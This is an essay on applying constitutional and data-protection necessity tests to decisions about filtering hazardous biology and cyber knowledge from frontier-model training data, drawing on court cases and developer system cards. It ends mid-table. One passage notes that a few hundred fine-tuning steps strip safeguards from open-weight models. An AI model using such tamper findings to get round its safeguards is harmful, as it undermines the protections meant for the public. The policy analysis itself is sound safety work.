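# Applying necessity tests to decide what knowledge frontier models should be trained on

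## What decides today what a frontier model learns?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text, computer code and other output by predicting what should come next. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the best-known ones. Each model gets its knowledge from an enormous collection of text. Some of that text covers subjects such as virology and computer security, where the same knowledge can help a vaccine laboratory or a weapons project. The people who assemble the collection decide whether the model will have such knowledge, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by not checking what the text contains.

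A necessity test could be used to decide what a frontier model learns. The test is whether an aim could be achieved as well by less harmful or less intrusive means. Courts apply it to laws that restrict rights, as one step of proportionality review, and data protection law and the oversight of dangerous research have their own versions. Applying it to AI training requires some idea of how knowledge gets into a model and who now chooses what goes in.

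### From text to knowledge

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely next time. A model that can predict the next word of a chemistry textbook has learned the chemistry in some form, as well as the grammar, without anyone entering the facts individually. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025, on "trillions of tokens", with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

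Mid-training follows, on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the clearest public example. The researchers trained their own models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion more with a higher share of instructive and specialist material. They call this second stage annealing, another common name for mid-training. Although the second stage is a tenth the size of the first, developers deliberately concentrate technical subjects in it, so a rule that covered only pretraining would miss a good deal of technical material.

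Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic lists as post-training methods human feedback and Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles to steer the model's answers.

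*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) takes the usual view that pretraining supplies capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training brings them out in a form people can use. This is surely close to right for facts, since a post-training score carries very little information and could hardly teach a model the genome of a virus. It is less obviously right for skills, because a model that attempts thousands of programming problems, with an automatic check on each attempt, can improve in ways that no document taught it.

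Anthropic's recent models also train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated, so a fact that a developer has removed from web pages could in principle return that way. A finished model can also use text it never trained on when a user pastes it in or a search tool retrieves it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied like this.

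### What a rule could aim at

Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate work but can also help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives examples from the two fields that come up most often. Virology can help a researcher create a vaccine or a malicious person design a deadly pathogen. In computer security, the same understanding of a serious flaw in a program lets an engineer patch it or an intruder exploit it, and their work differs only at the last step.

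The definition of "dual-use" has no clear boundary. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic experiment on removing weapons-related text, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out that even generic scientific ability might help a malicious user. They leave open how precisely anyone can separate the harmful part from the rest. Taken literally, "dual-use" covers most of an undergraduate biology degree, so a rule that excluded all dual-use knowledge would exclude far too much. The rule needs a narrower target, and there is more than one candidate.

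The most convenient unit to filter is the document, such as a journal article, a web page or a forum thread. An inspector could check whether a document is in the training data. Most data filtering, the removal of selected material before training, works at this level. A program called a classifier scores each document, and the developer drops those above a chosen threshold. The drawback is that one document holds many facts, most of them harmless.

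A rule could instead target a fact, such as how a particular laboratory technique works. The same fact may appear in a paper, a review of that paper, lecture notes and a news report, so removing the original may change nothing. It may also survive in fragments of other documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on documents in English. A few of these contained a French phrase or sentence, and the model picked up basic French. This is one reason why Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens and leave the rest of the document in place.

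The third candidate is a capability, meaning what a person can do with the model's help. Developers already write their safety thresholds in these terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the threshold "CB-1" as the point at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. A system card, or model card, is the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Measuring a capability requires trials with people as well as test questions. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards off, scored 63 percent,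 although every participant made critical errors. Anthropic said it remained unsure how much theoretical knowledge matters compared with hands-on laboratory skill.

A capability depends on facts, on the model's skill in combining them, on its tools and on the user, so no document corresponds to it. This is a problem for any necessity test, because the harm that justifies a restriction lies in the capability, while documents are easiest for a developer to remove. Choosing which of the two to test can also decide the result in advance. Modern pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, according to O'Brien and colleagues, and almost none of these is necessary on its own. But a vaccine researcher has a strong case that a model needs competence in virology.

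### Why open weights raise the stakes

A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. A closed-weight model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, block some of the answers, tighten the blocking later or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over them. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Users can also remove safeguards that were added late in training. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering, and report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid them. Choosing the training data is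 therefore close to the last safety decision that the developer makes alone.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take back any dangerous knowledge they contain, but anyone with the relevant text and enough computing power can train the model further to add useful knowledge that was left out. This is a reason for more caution with open weights, though a limited one, because an attacker who has the missing text can add dangerous knowledge in the same way. Researchers have begun to measure how much effort this takes, which is called the model's tamper resistance.

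A developer that keeps its weights closed can also let the model learn the material and then control who can use what it learned. Anthropic does this with its most capable models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 models. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, so Anthropic's data filters left in enough material for the model to acquire them.

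### What developers disclose about filtering

Anthropic's public account of filtering in its released models is very short. The company states in the training data section of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Deduplication means deleting repeated copies. Classification means using a program to sort documents into classes, which could be based on writing quality, language, safety or anything else. Anthropic doesn't say in that section which subjects it filtered, how much it removed or what effect the filtering had. The wording is nearly identical in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published that June, and the same phrase was already in the Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the November 2026 models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no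 meaningful differences between its training summary and the earlier ones.

Anthropic's researchers have disclosed more about their experiments. Chen and colleagues said they were filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described six ways of detecting it, and published how the filter they chose affected test scores. They did not report what share of the data the filter removed, or whether Anthropic had trained any released version of Claude on data filtered this way.

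OpenAI has told the public somewhat more, at least about its open-weight models. In the gpt-oss card it states that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI was therefore already screening pretraining data for weapons-related material in an earlier model whose weights it did not release. The company's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, also gives a figure, which is rare. It reports that OpenAI used about half as much of several biology-related datasets as it otherwise would have. Outsiders don't know which datasets these were, so they cannot tell whether the model lost some knowledge of dangerous pathogens or of photosynthesis.

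OpenAI describes its filtering for GPT-5, a closed model from the same year, in broader terms. The filtering aims to maintain data quality, reduce personal information and keep out harmful or sensitive content. OpenAI's example of such content is sexual material involving minors.

Rathi and Radford list Google and Meta among the developers that use "basic data filtering" for safety, citing the companies' own technical reports. They say the same of OpenAI, and add that most frontier laboratories do something similar. This shows that the practice is common, but not how strict any one company's filter is.

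Some of this reticence has commercial causes. A researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright. She said they could certainly filter out hazardous material, but "who knows if they do it". There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since an exact list of removed papers would help malicious people find hazardous material. That argument applies to titles and passages, but not obviously to totals. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their stricter filter removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents, and a company could publish a similar figure without helping anyone build a weapon.

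### The considerations that decide now

Quality comes first in OpenAI's description of its GPT-5 data, and low quality is the reason for much of what any developer discards. Publishers' wishes also matter. Anthropic's web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, follows site owners' instructions in a file called "robots.txt" and skips pages that require a password. A publisher can therefore keep a virology article out of Claude's training data for purely commercial reasons. The training data section of Claude's system card describes no comparable way for a biosecurity specialist worried about the same article to have it excluded.

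Cost also affects what a model learns. When Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on sample documents, the most accurate was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining collection, so they used a much smaller one. Anthropic gives cost as an objection to filtering itself, because a company that wanted one model with advanced virology and another without it would have to train two, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive at frontier scale.

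Finally, each developer acts on its own view of risk. Anthropic sets its own capability thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. In May 2025 it focused its internal weapons testing on biology, ran no chemical evaluations of its own, and relied on government partners for nuclear and radiological risks. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, so it released the model under stricter protections. This rule of caution applied to deployment, and Anthropic's published descriptions of its training data include no similar rule about what a model should learn.

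Quality, copyright, cost and private judgments of risk now settle most choices about what a frontier model learns. These are reasonable concerns for a company, but none of them requires it to ask whether a model needs a given body of hazardous knowledge, or whether a less dangerous selection would serve the same users equally well. Nor do they require a company that removes such knowledge to ask whether a milder safeguard would have protected the public with less harm to science.

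## How do courts decide whether a restriction is necessary?

In many countries, a government that limits a fundamental right, such as free speech or freedom of religion, must be ready to convince a court that the limit was necessary. Judges have spent decades working out what "necessary" means here, and most now use a method called proportionality review. AI developers do not have this duty to justify limits on rights. A company that filters its own training data does not limit anyone's constitutional rights in this way, so the method applies only by analogy. It is still the most fully developed necessity test, and lawyers have long argued over its weak points.

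The court reviews a restriction in four steps. First, the restriction's aim must be legitimate. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, gives public safety as an aim that qualifies and racial "purity" as one that never could. Second, the restriction must be suitable, meaning that it does something to advance the aim. Third, it must be necessary, so it fails if a less restrictive measure would advance the aim at least as well. The fourth step is balancing, in which the court weighs the restriction's benefits against the harm to the right.

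A measure can fail at balancing even when nothing milder would have worked. *Necessity and proportionality* (Bilchitz, 2014) borrows an example from the German scholar and former judge Dieter Grimm, in which a law lets the police shoot a person dead when this is the only way to protect someone's property. Protecting property is a lawful aim, shooting achieves it, and by assumption no gentler method would. The balancing step is the only point at which a court can object that a life is worth more than property.

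### From Prussian police law to the EU Charter

The idea has roots in Prussian police law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was the first court to use it extensively for fundamental rights. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* traces the court's practice of balancing to its 1958 Lüth decision, which concerned a call to boycott a film.

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a similar test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), which Canadian judges still call the Oakes test. A drug law required courts to presume that anyone caught with narcotics intended to traffic in them, unless the accused could prove otherwise. The court struck down the presumption because possessing a small quantity is poor evidence of intent to traffic. This meant the law failed at suitability, which rarely happens.

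In Europe, the necessity requirement is written into law. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on a right only if the law provides for it and it leaves the essence of the right intact. The limit must also be proportionate, necessary, and aimed at a recognized general interest or at protecting other people's rights. The older European Convention on Human Rights permits certain limits on privacy, religion, expression and assembly if they are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights explained this phrase in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), where it found that British authorities had not violated the Convention by seizing copies of a handbook for schoolchildren. The court held that "necessary" demands more than "useful" or "desirable" but less than "indispensable". A restriction must answer a "pressing social need", and national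 authorities have some room to judge whether one exists.

### A driver's licence without a photograph

All four steps are easy to follow in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Alberta introduced photographs on driver's licences in 1974 but exempted people who objected on religious grounds. By 2003 about 450 people held a licence without a photograph, and more than half of them were Hutterites, members of a Christian group that lives in self-sufficient farming colonies. Members of the Wilson Colony believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to pose willingly for a photograph.

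In 2003 the province ended the exemption because it wanted a picture of every licence holder in a facial recognition database. Software would check that a person renewing a licence was its real holder, and that a new applicant did not already have a licence under another name. The province offered to leave the photograph off the colony members' cards if it could keep one in the database. The members refused, and proposed licences with no photograph, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes".

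Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for a four-to-three majority, readily accepted the aim of protecting the licensing system from identity theft. Suitability was also easy to establish, because the province had to show only that the rule could reasonably be expected to help. An official explained in an affidavit how a fraudster might exploit a licence with no matching picture.

At the necessity step, the majority considered the colony's proposal for a stamped licence. The stamp might stop someone who stole the card, but not someone who forged a new document in the holder's name, because the database would have no photo to check it against. McLachlin concluded that the proposal would "significantly compromise" the aim and did not count as an alternative.

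The remaining step was to weigh the rule's benefits against its harms, and the majority upheld the rule. It accepted that nobody could say exactly how much fraud the exemption would cause, but found the risk real. Without the exemption, the colony could hire drivers or arrange other transport. That would cost money and reduce its self-sufficiency, but its members would still have a meaningful choice about whether to follow their religion.

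Justice Rosalie Abella thought the balance plainly favoured the Hutterites. More than 700,000 Albertans had no driver's licence and so were already missing from the database, so she thought leaving out about 250 Hutterites would make little difference. Exemptions over 29 years had produced no evidence of harm, and colony members needed to drive to fight fires and to get medical care for 48 children and 8 diabetics. McLachlin replied that Abella had misidentified Alberta's aim, which was to protect its licensing system rather than to reduce identity theft in general. The 700,000 people without licences were outside that system.

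Much of the disagreement comes from how each judge described the aim. Almost any exemption defeats the aim of minimizing a risk within one system, but a small exemption barely affects the aim of noticeably reducing identity theft. A developer could likewise settle a dispute about training data by how it describes its aim. If its stated aim is to keep as little hazardous knowledge as possible in a model's weights, only removal would achieve that, but if it is to prevent novices from getting help with a weapon, blocking certain answers might be enough.

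### How good must the alternative be?

German judges hold that a law is necessary if the legislature had no other means that was "equally effective" and less restrictive. If courts read this literally, very few milder alternatives can meet the test, because real alternatives nearly always differ a little in how well they work or what they cost. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, accepts this result and requires an alternative to achieve the aim to the same degree, at no extra expense to the state. Almost every government measure then passes, and Bilchitz objects that this makes the necessity step nearly redundant.

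Courts don't always require an alternative to be as effective as the restriction. Germany once banned the sale of certain sweets made mainly of puffed rice with cocoa powder, to keep shoppers from mistaking them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban, reasoning that a label would protect shoppers equally well. It would not, since some people don't read labels and a ban prevents every mistaken purchase. The judges must have meant that a label would work well enough.

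Israel's Supreme Court took the strict approach in the Beit Sourik case, which concerned the route of the separation barrier between Israelis and Palestinians. The applicants proposed other routes that would have harmed Palestinian villagers less. The judges accepted the army's view that these routes would provide somewhat less security, so they held that the army's route was necessary. But they rejected the route at the balancing step, because the small gain in security did not justify the harm to the villagers.

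The strict reading can also make the test too harsh. If a judge treats an alternative as equally effective, the law fails even if the alternative restricts the right only slightly less. Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court remarked in 1979 that only an unimaginative judge could fail to think of something "a little less 'drastic'". Bilchitz applies this reasoning to Germany's rule that cigarette packets must carry health warnings. A public education campaign, which manufacturers could help to fund, might protect health better and would require nothing on the packets. On a strict reading, the warnings might then be unconstitutional, which few people would accept.

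Bilchitz proposes what he calls a moderate interpretation of necessity. The court lists the feasible alternatives and says openly what it counts as feasible. It keeps those that would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", a phrase he takes from McLachlin's judgment in the Hutterite case. It then estimates roughly how far each one would restrict the right. Finally, it compares them with the government's measure and decides which is best, considering both effectiveness and harm. The court can therefore prefer an alternative that is slightly less effective but much less harmful. Bilchitz argues that the army's route in Beit Sourik should have failed at the necessity step.

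Grimm objects that if judges weigh gains and losses while they are supposedly looking for alternatives, value judgments enter unnoticed and the result is harder to predict. Bilchitz replies that the weighing at this stage is narrower, because the court is choosing between ways of reaching the same aim. It decides whether the aim justifies the restriction only at the balancing step. I think this distinction holds up, but the moderate wording guarantees less than he hopes. McLachlin wrote that an alternative need not match the measure exactly, but a few paragraphs later she dismissed the colony's proposal because it involved some increase in risk. She could do so because Alberta had described its aim as keeping that risk to a minimum.

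The strict and moderate readings would probably lead to different decisions about training data. No safeguard on a finished model has exactly the same effect as removing a document, so a strict reader could approve almost any filter without considering how much it would hinder science. Under the moderate reading, the developer would at least have to compare the filter with those safeguards.

### Strict scrutiny in the United States

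American courts consider alternatives under a different test, strict scrutiny, which they apply to several kinds of law, including laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. In speech cases, this generally means that the law must be the least restrictive means of serving the interest. The test has no separate balancing step, so any weighing has to happen when judges decide what counts as compelling or narrowly tailored.

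*Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) shows how demanding a necessity test can be. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to let children reach sexual material that was harmful to them. The US Supreme Court kept the law on hold, by five votes to four, because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work less well than the law. The majority thought filters might work better, since they could also block foreign sites. The test is worded much like the German one, but in practice American judges start out suspicious of the law and count any doubt about the alternative against the government.

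Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that parents could already buy filters when Congress passed the law. He considered filters part of the status quo, and argued that keeping the status quo is always less restrictive than changing it. If an AI model already refuses dangerous requests, people could similarly disagree about whether those refusals are a milder alternative to removing data or the baseline that removal is meant to improve.

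### Putting numbers on the balance

Critics have long complained that balancing is guesswork. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that it happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively", since there are no rational standards for it. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, answers with what he calls the weight formula:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

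The top line describes the right the measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the interest it protects. On the top, *I* is the intensity of the interference with the right. On the bottom, it is the harm the protected interest would suffer if the government did nothing. *W* with a single subscript is the abstract weight of each principle, its importance apart from the case at hand. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. *R* is the reliability of the evidence. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate, and if it is below 1, the measure stands.

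Alexy grades intensity and abstract weight as light, moderate or serious, and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. He doubles the value each time because he thinks a right gives increasingly strong protection as the interference gets worse. Reliability counts as 1 if the premises are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The numbers illustrate judgments that a court has to defend in words, since Alexy does not believe that anyone can measure a right precisely.

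Alexy tries the formula on a 1994 case in which the German Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The ban's effect on liberty was certain, so reliability on that side is 1. The court found the legislature's claims about the dangers of the drug no more than "maintainable", which gives 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, the denominator is only 4 × 1/2 = 2. A moderate interference with liberty scores 2, making the ratio 1, so the ban could survive only if the interference was moderate at most. The formula did not decide the case, since Alexy worked backwards from the outcome to the value that the judges must have assumed. But it exposes a hidden premise, that a ban backed by criminal penalties is only a moderate interference, which a reader may well doubt.

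Suppose that a developer wants to remove a body of virology papers, that the danger it fears is serious, and that the evidence for this danger is only plausible. With equal abstract weights, which cancel out, the result depends on what researchers would lose and how well anyone can show it:

| Loss to research | Evidence for the loss | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Certain | (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) | 2: removal fails |
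| Moderate | Certain | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) | 1: a tie |
| Moderate | Plausible | (2 × ½) ÷ (4 × ½) | ½: removal stands |

These values are invented. In the last two rows, the loss to research is the same and only the quality of the evidence differs. Ties are common on such a coarse scale. Borowski explains that under the usual definition of proportionality, the government's measure stands in a tie. He adds that this is a choice about who should get the benefit of the doubt, and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

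*Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* describes Alexy's theory as an only partly accurate account of the case law. The theory is least accurate for decisions in which the Constitutional Court struck down a statute. Alexy's formula is therefore better read as a proposal for how to set out an argument than as a record of how German judges decide.

### Do the two sides share a measure?

Some critics reject the weighing itself. The legal philosopher Stavros Tsakyrakis argues in *Total Freedom* that proportionality treats a conflict of values as a matter of intensity or degree and assumes that a common metric can measure both sides, as if they were natural forces. He argues that judges then stop asking what is right or wrong. Veel reports in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making* that Justice Antonin Scalia had made a similar complaint, comparing such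 balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

Francisco Urbina's *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* takes the objection furthest, arguing that courts should give up the method altogether. According to the review *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, he would replace it with rights that the law defines narrowly and that a government may never limit. A judge would then decide whether an act falls inside the defined category, without weighing anything. Mathews (2021), who has written in defence of proportionality, finds Urbina's case unconvincing but thinks the book clarifies where supporters and critics of proportionality disagree.

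Alexy replies that judges compare only the constitutional importance of the two things, and that a rough scale is enough for this. His example is a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court awarded the officer 12,000 marks in damages, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. The Constitutional Court found that "born murderer" caused moderate injury at most, because it was part of a running joke in which the magazine gave similar labels to other people, including the federal president. That injury did not justify damages. The court found "cripple" seriously humiliating and let damages stand for that insult. Although humiliation and free speech can't be measured in units, the court gave reasons for each ranking that a reader can follow and dispute.

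Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, who defended Alexy's theory against Tsakyrakis in 2012, argue that the formula shows only how the parts of an argument fit together. They say a judge needs moral reasoning to justify calling an interference light or serious, so the method does not leave it out.

Kai Möller moves further away from treating balancing as arithmetic. In *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, a rejoinder to Urbina, he says that to "balance" privacy and security is simply to develop a moral argument about how much of each to protect. Such an argument doesn't need a common measure, so the lack of one is not a problem. But the method gives a judge much less guidance. Urbina had already argued that open-ended moral reasoning leaves judges without the help that law ought to give them, and Möller's answer makes that objection harder to dismiss.

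The objection is weaker against decisions about training data than against the magazine case. If a filter slows vaccine research but also makes an epidemic less likely, both effects partly concern illness and death, which people know how to compare. Freedom of inquiry is harder to include in that comparison. But the larger obstacle is that nobody knows how likely the epidemic is or how much the research would suffer.

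### When nobody can be sure

Courts face this problem constantly because most laws rest on predictions. Bilchitz quotes Choudhry's (2006) observation that public policy relies on approximations and sometimes "even educated guesses". Judges usually defer to the legislature, accepting its prediction if it is reasonable, even if they might have predicted something else.

In the Hutterite case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government need only show that reason and the evidence suggest a law will deliver its benefits, not prove that it will. McLachlin warned that few laws would pass if legislatures had to wait for proof. She also said that courts defer more to complex regulation than to criminal laws that threaten a person's liberty.

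Deference has limits, however. McLachlin contrasted Alberta's evidence with that in an earlier case, in which the owners of a building objected to the temporary huts that Jewish residents put up on their balconies for a religious festival, claiming they were a safety hazard. The owners had no evidence that any emergency exit was blocked, and the residents had offered to keep the exits clear, so the court treated the risk as speculation. Alberta could at least describe how a missing photograph would weaken its checks. A developer who fears that certain papers could help an attacker might likewise have to explain how, step by step, but would not have to wait for an attack.

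German judges distinguish three levels of review. At the strictest, they examine the content of the legislature's reasoning intensively. At the middle level, they ask whether its view is plausible, and at the loosest, whether it is evidently wrong. The level depends on the subject, how clearly anyone could judge it, and the interests at stake. Alexy's reliability values correspond to these levels, and he adds the rule that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its premises must be.

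Bilchitz objects to deference as a general policy. He argues that it makes little sense to let the body whose measure is under challenge decide whether the measure was necessary, and that courts have failed to say clearly when they will defer. He would have both sides produce evidence about the alternatives. Courts should then defer to the government's expertise only where the evidence is finely balanced, and only on subjects the government knows better. The people whose right is restricted may know more about the harm to it. By the same reasoning, a developer's security staff might deserve some trust about how attackers could use a model, while virologists would deserve more trust about how a restriction would harm their work.

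Courts usually defer to legislatures partly for their expertise and partly because voters elected them. No AI company can claim the second reason. Deference also depends on how carefully the decision was made. Borowski notes that a frantic vote by a handful of members of parliament deserves less deference than the result of a thorough debate. Similarly, a developer could reasonably ask for some leeway if it published the alternatives it had considered and its evidence on each, but not if it released only a single sentence about its filters.

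## How does data protection law decide whether data are needed?

Under data protection law, an organization that wants to use data must show that the use is necessary. In proportionality review, a constitutional court instead examines whether a restriction is necessary. If the data protection test applied to hazardous text, developers would need a reason to include a document in the training data, whereas proportionality review would require a reason to remove it.

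The best-known data protection law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The organization that decides why and how to use such data is the "controller". "Use" is meant broadly and includes collecting a web page that mentions someone or training a model on that page.

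### Purpose first, then need

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), allows a controller to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later uses that conflict with those purposes. Data minimization, in Article 5(1)(c), requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. The purpose has to be specified first, because nobody can tell whether a shop needs its customers' dates of birth without knowing what the shop plans to do with them.

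*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) divides the second rule, data minimization, into relevance, limitation and adequacy. Relevance would stop the shop from using dates of birth to recommend products, unless the recommendations are astrological. Limitation means finding the smallest amount of data that serves the purpose. Adequacy can require the controller to collect more data, for example when a dataset contains so few people from a minority group that results for that group may be inaccurate.

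Recital 39, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the GDPR, contains the necessity test. Under this test, controllers should process personal data only if they could not "reasonably" achieve the purpose by other means. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of minimization in machine learning, that violations of the rule have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars.

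A controller also needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 6. Apart from consent, each requires the processing to be necessary for a particular purpose, such as performing a contract with the person concerned. AI developers can hardly ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so they often rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for "legitimate interests".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, sets out the test for the legitimate interest basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the controller must have a legitimate interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, which means that it must serve the interest and that no less intrusive way of doing so exists. Third, the rights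 and interests of the people in the data must not override the controller's interest. The test is close to proportionality review, but it considers suitability as part of necessity. The controller must document its reasoning at each step and be able to demonstrate that it complies.

### Huber and Meta

How good an alternative must be is as contested in data protection law as in constitutional law. Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, objected to Germany storing his details in a central register of foreign nationals, because it kept no such register of its own citizens. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on his case in 2008, under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

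Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court, argued that the register was unlawful if the immigration authorities could enforce the residence rules another way, such as through local registers. The alternative did not have to work as well as the central register. In words the EDPB quotes, "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately".

The Court was less demanding of the state. It allowed a central register that held only the data needed to apply the residence rules, provided that centralization let authorities apply them more effectively. But it did not accept that statistics required named records, because anonymous data would be enough.

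Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to get users' consent before combining their Facebook data with records of what they did on other websites and apps. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to provide a personalized service. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to a purpose that is integral to the contract. Personalization may be useful to users, but Meta could apparently offer a social network without it.

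On legitimate interests, the Court asked whether Meta could reasonably achieve its aims "just as effectively" by less restrictive means. This test is close to the strict reading of necessity, though the word "reasonably" softens it. The Court also doubted that a wish to improve the product could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing. A developer whose only justification for its training data is that they improve the model would be relying on a similar interest.

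### A train ticket without "Monsieur" or "Madame"

A clear example of the test is a case about SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online and required every customer to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns against discrimination, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, that nobody needs to know a passenger's gender identity to sell a ticket. The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse challenged that decision before France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. The Court answered in January 2025.

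The railway wanted to personalize its commercial messages in line with common practice. The Court looked first at the contract. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU finds customer's title is not necessary data*, it accepted that communicating with customers could be integral to the contract, since the company has to send the ticket, announce changes to the journey and deal with problems afterwards. But none of these messages has to address the customer by gender. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), says the company could use generic, inclusive greetings, which would be "a workable and less intrusive solution".

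The company also argued that it might need to know a passenger's gender to assign places in night-train carriages reserved for one gender. The Court replied that this could not justify asking every customer, including those who travelled by day. The company could limit the question to people who wanted that service.

Legitimate interests did not justify the practice either. The Court of Justice of the EU listed three circumstances, any one of which would defeat this basis: the company did not tell customers what interest it was pursuing when it collected their titles, it went beyond what was strictly necessary for that interest, or the customers' rights outweighed that interest, particularly where there was a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity. The Court added that a customer's right to object has no bearing on whether the processing is necessary, so a company cannot make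 unneeded data necessary by offering an opt-out.

The result in Mousse depended on how the Court described the purpose. Customers' titles are indispensable if the purpose is to greet them as "Monsieur" or "Madame", but the Court considered what the messages were for and found that they worked without the titles. It did not treat the company's description of its aim as decisive, whereas Alberta largely won the Hutterite case by defining its aim as minimizing risk within its own licensing system.

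Mousse was also an easy case, because the alternative was obvious and had almost no drawbacks. It is much harder to say what a system loses when it learns from less data, and computer scientists have tried to measure this.

### How much data does a system need?

Biega and colleagues tested film recommendations using about 2,500 users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Each user had rated at least 45 films. The system received all the ratings from 70 percent of the users. For the rest, the researchers set some ratings aside, gave the system only a few of the others, and measured how well it predicted the ones set aside.

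They used two standard methods. The first, k-nearest neighbours, predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The second, called SVD, describes each user and film by 30 hidden characteristics that it infers from the ratings. The table gives the average error on a scale from half a star to five stars, when the researchers chose the visible ratings at random:

| Ratings visible per user | Share of data withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, SVD |
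|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

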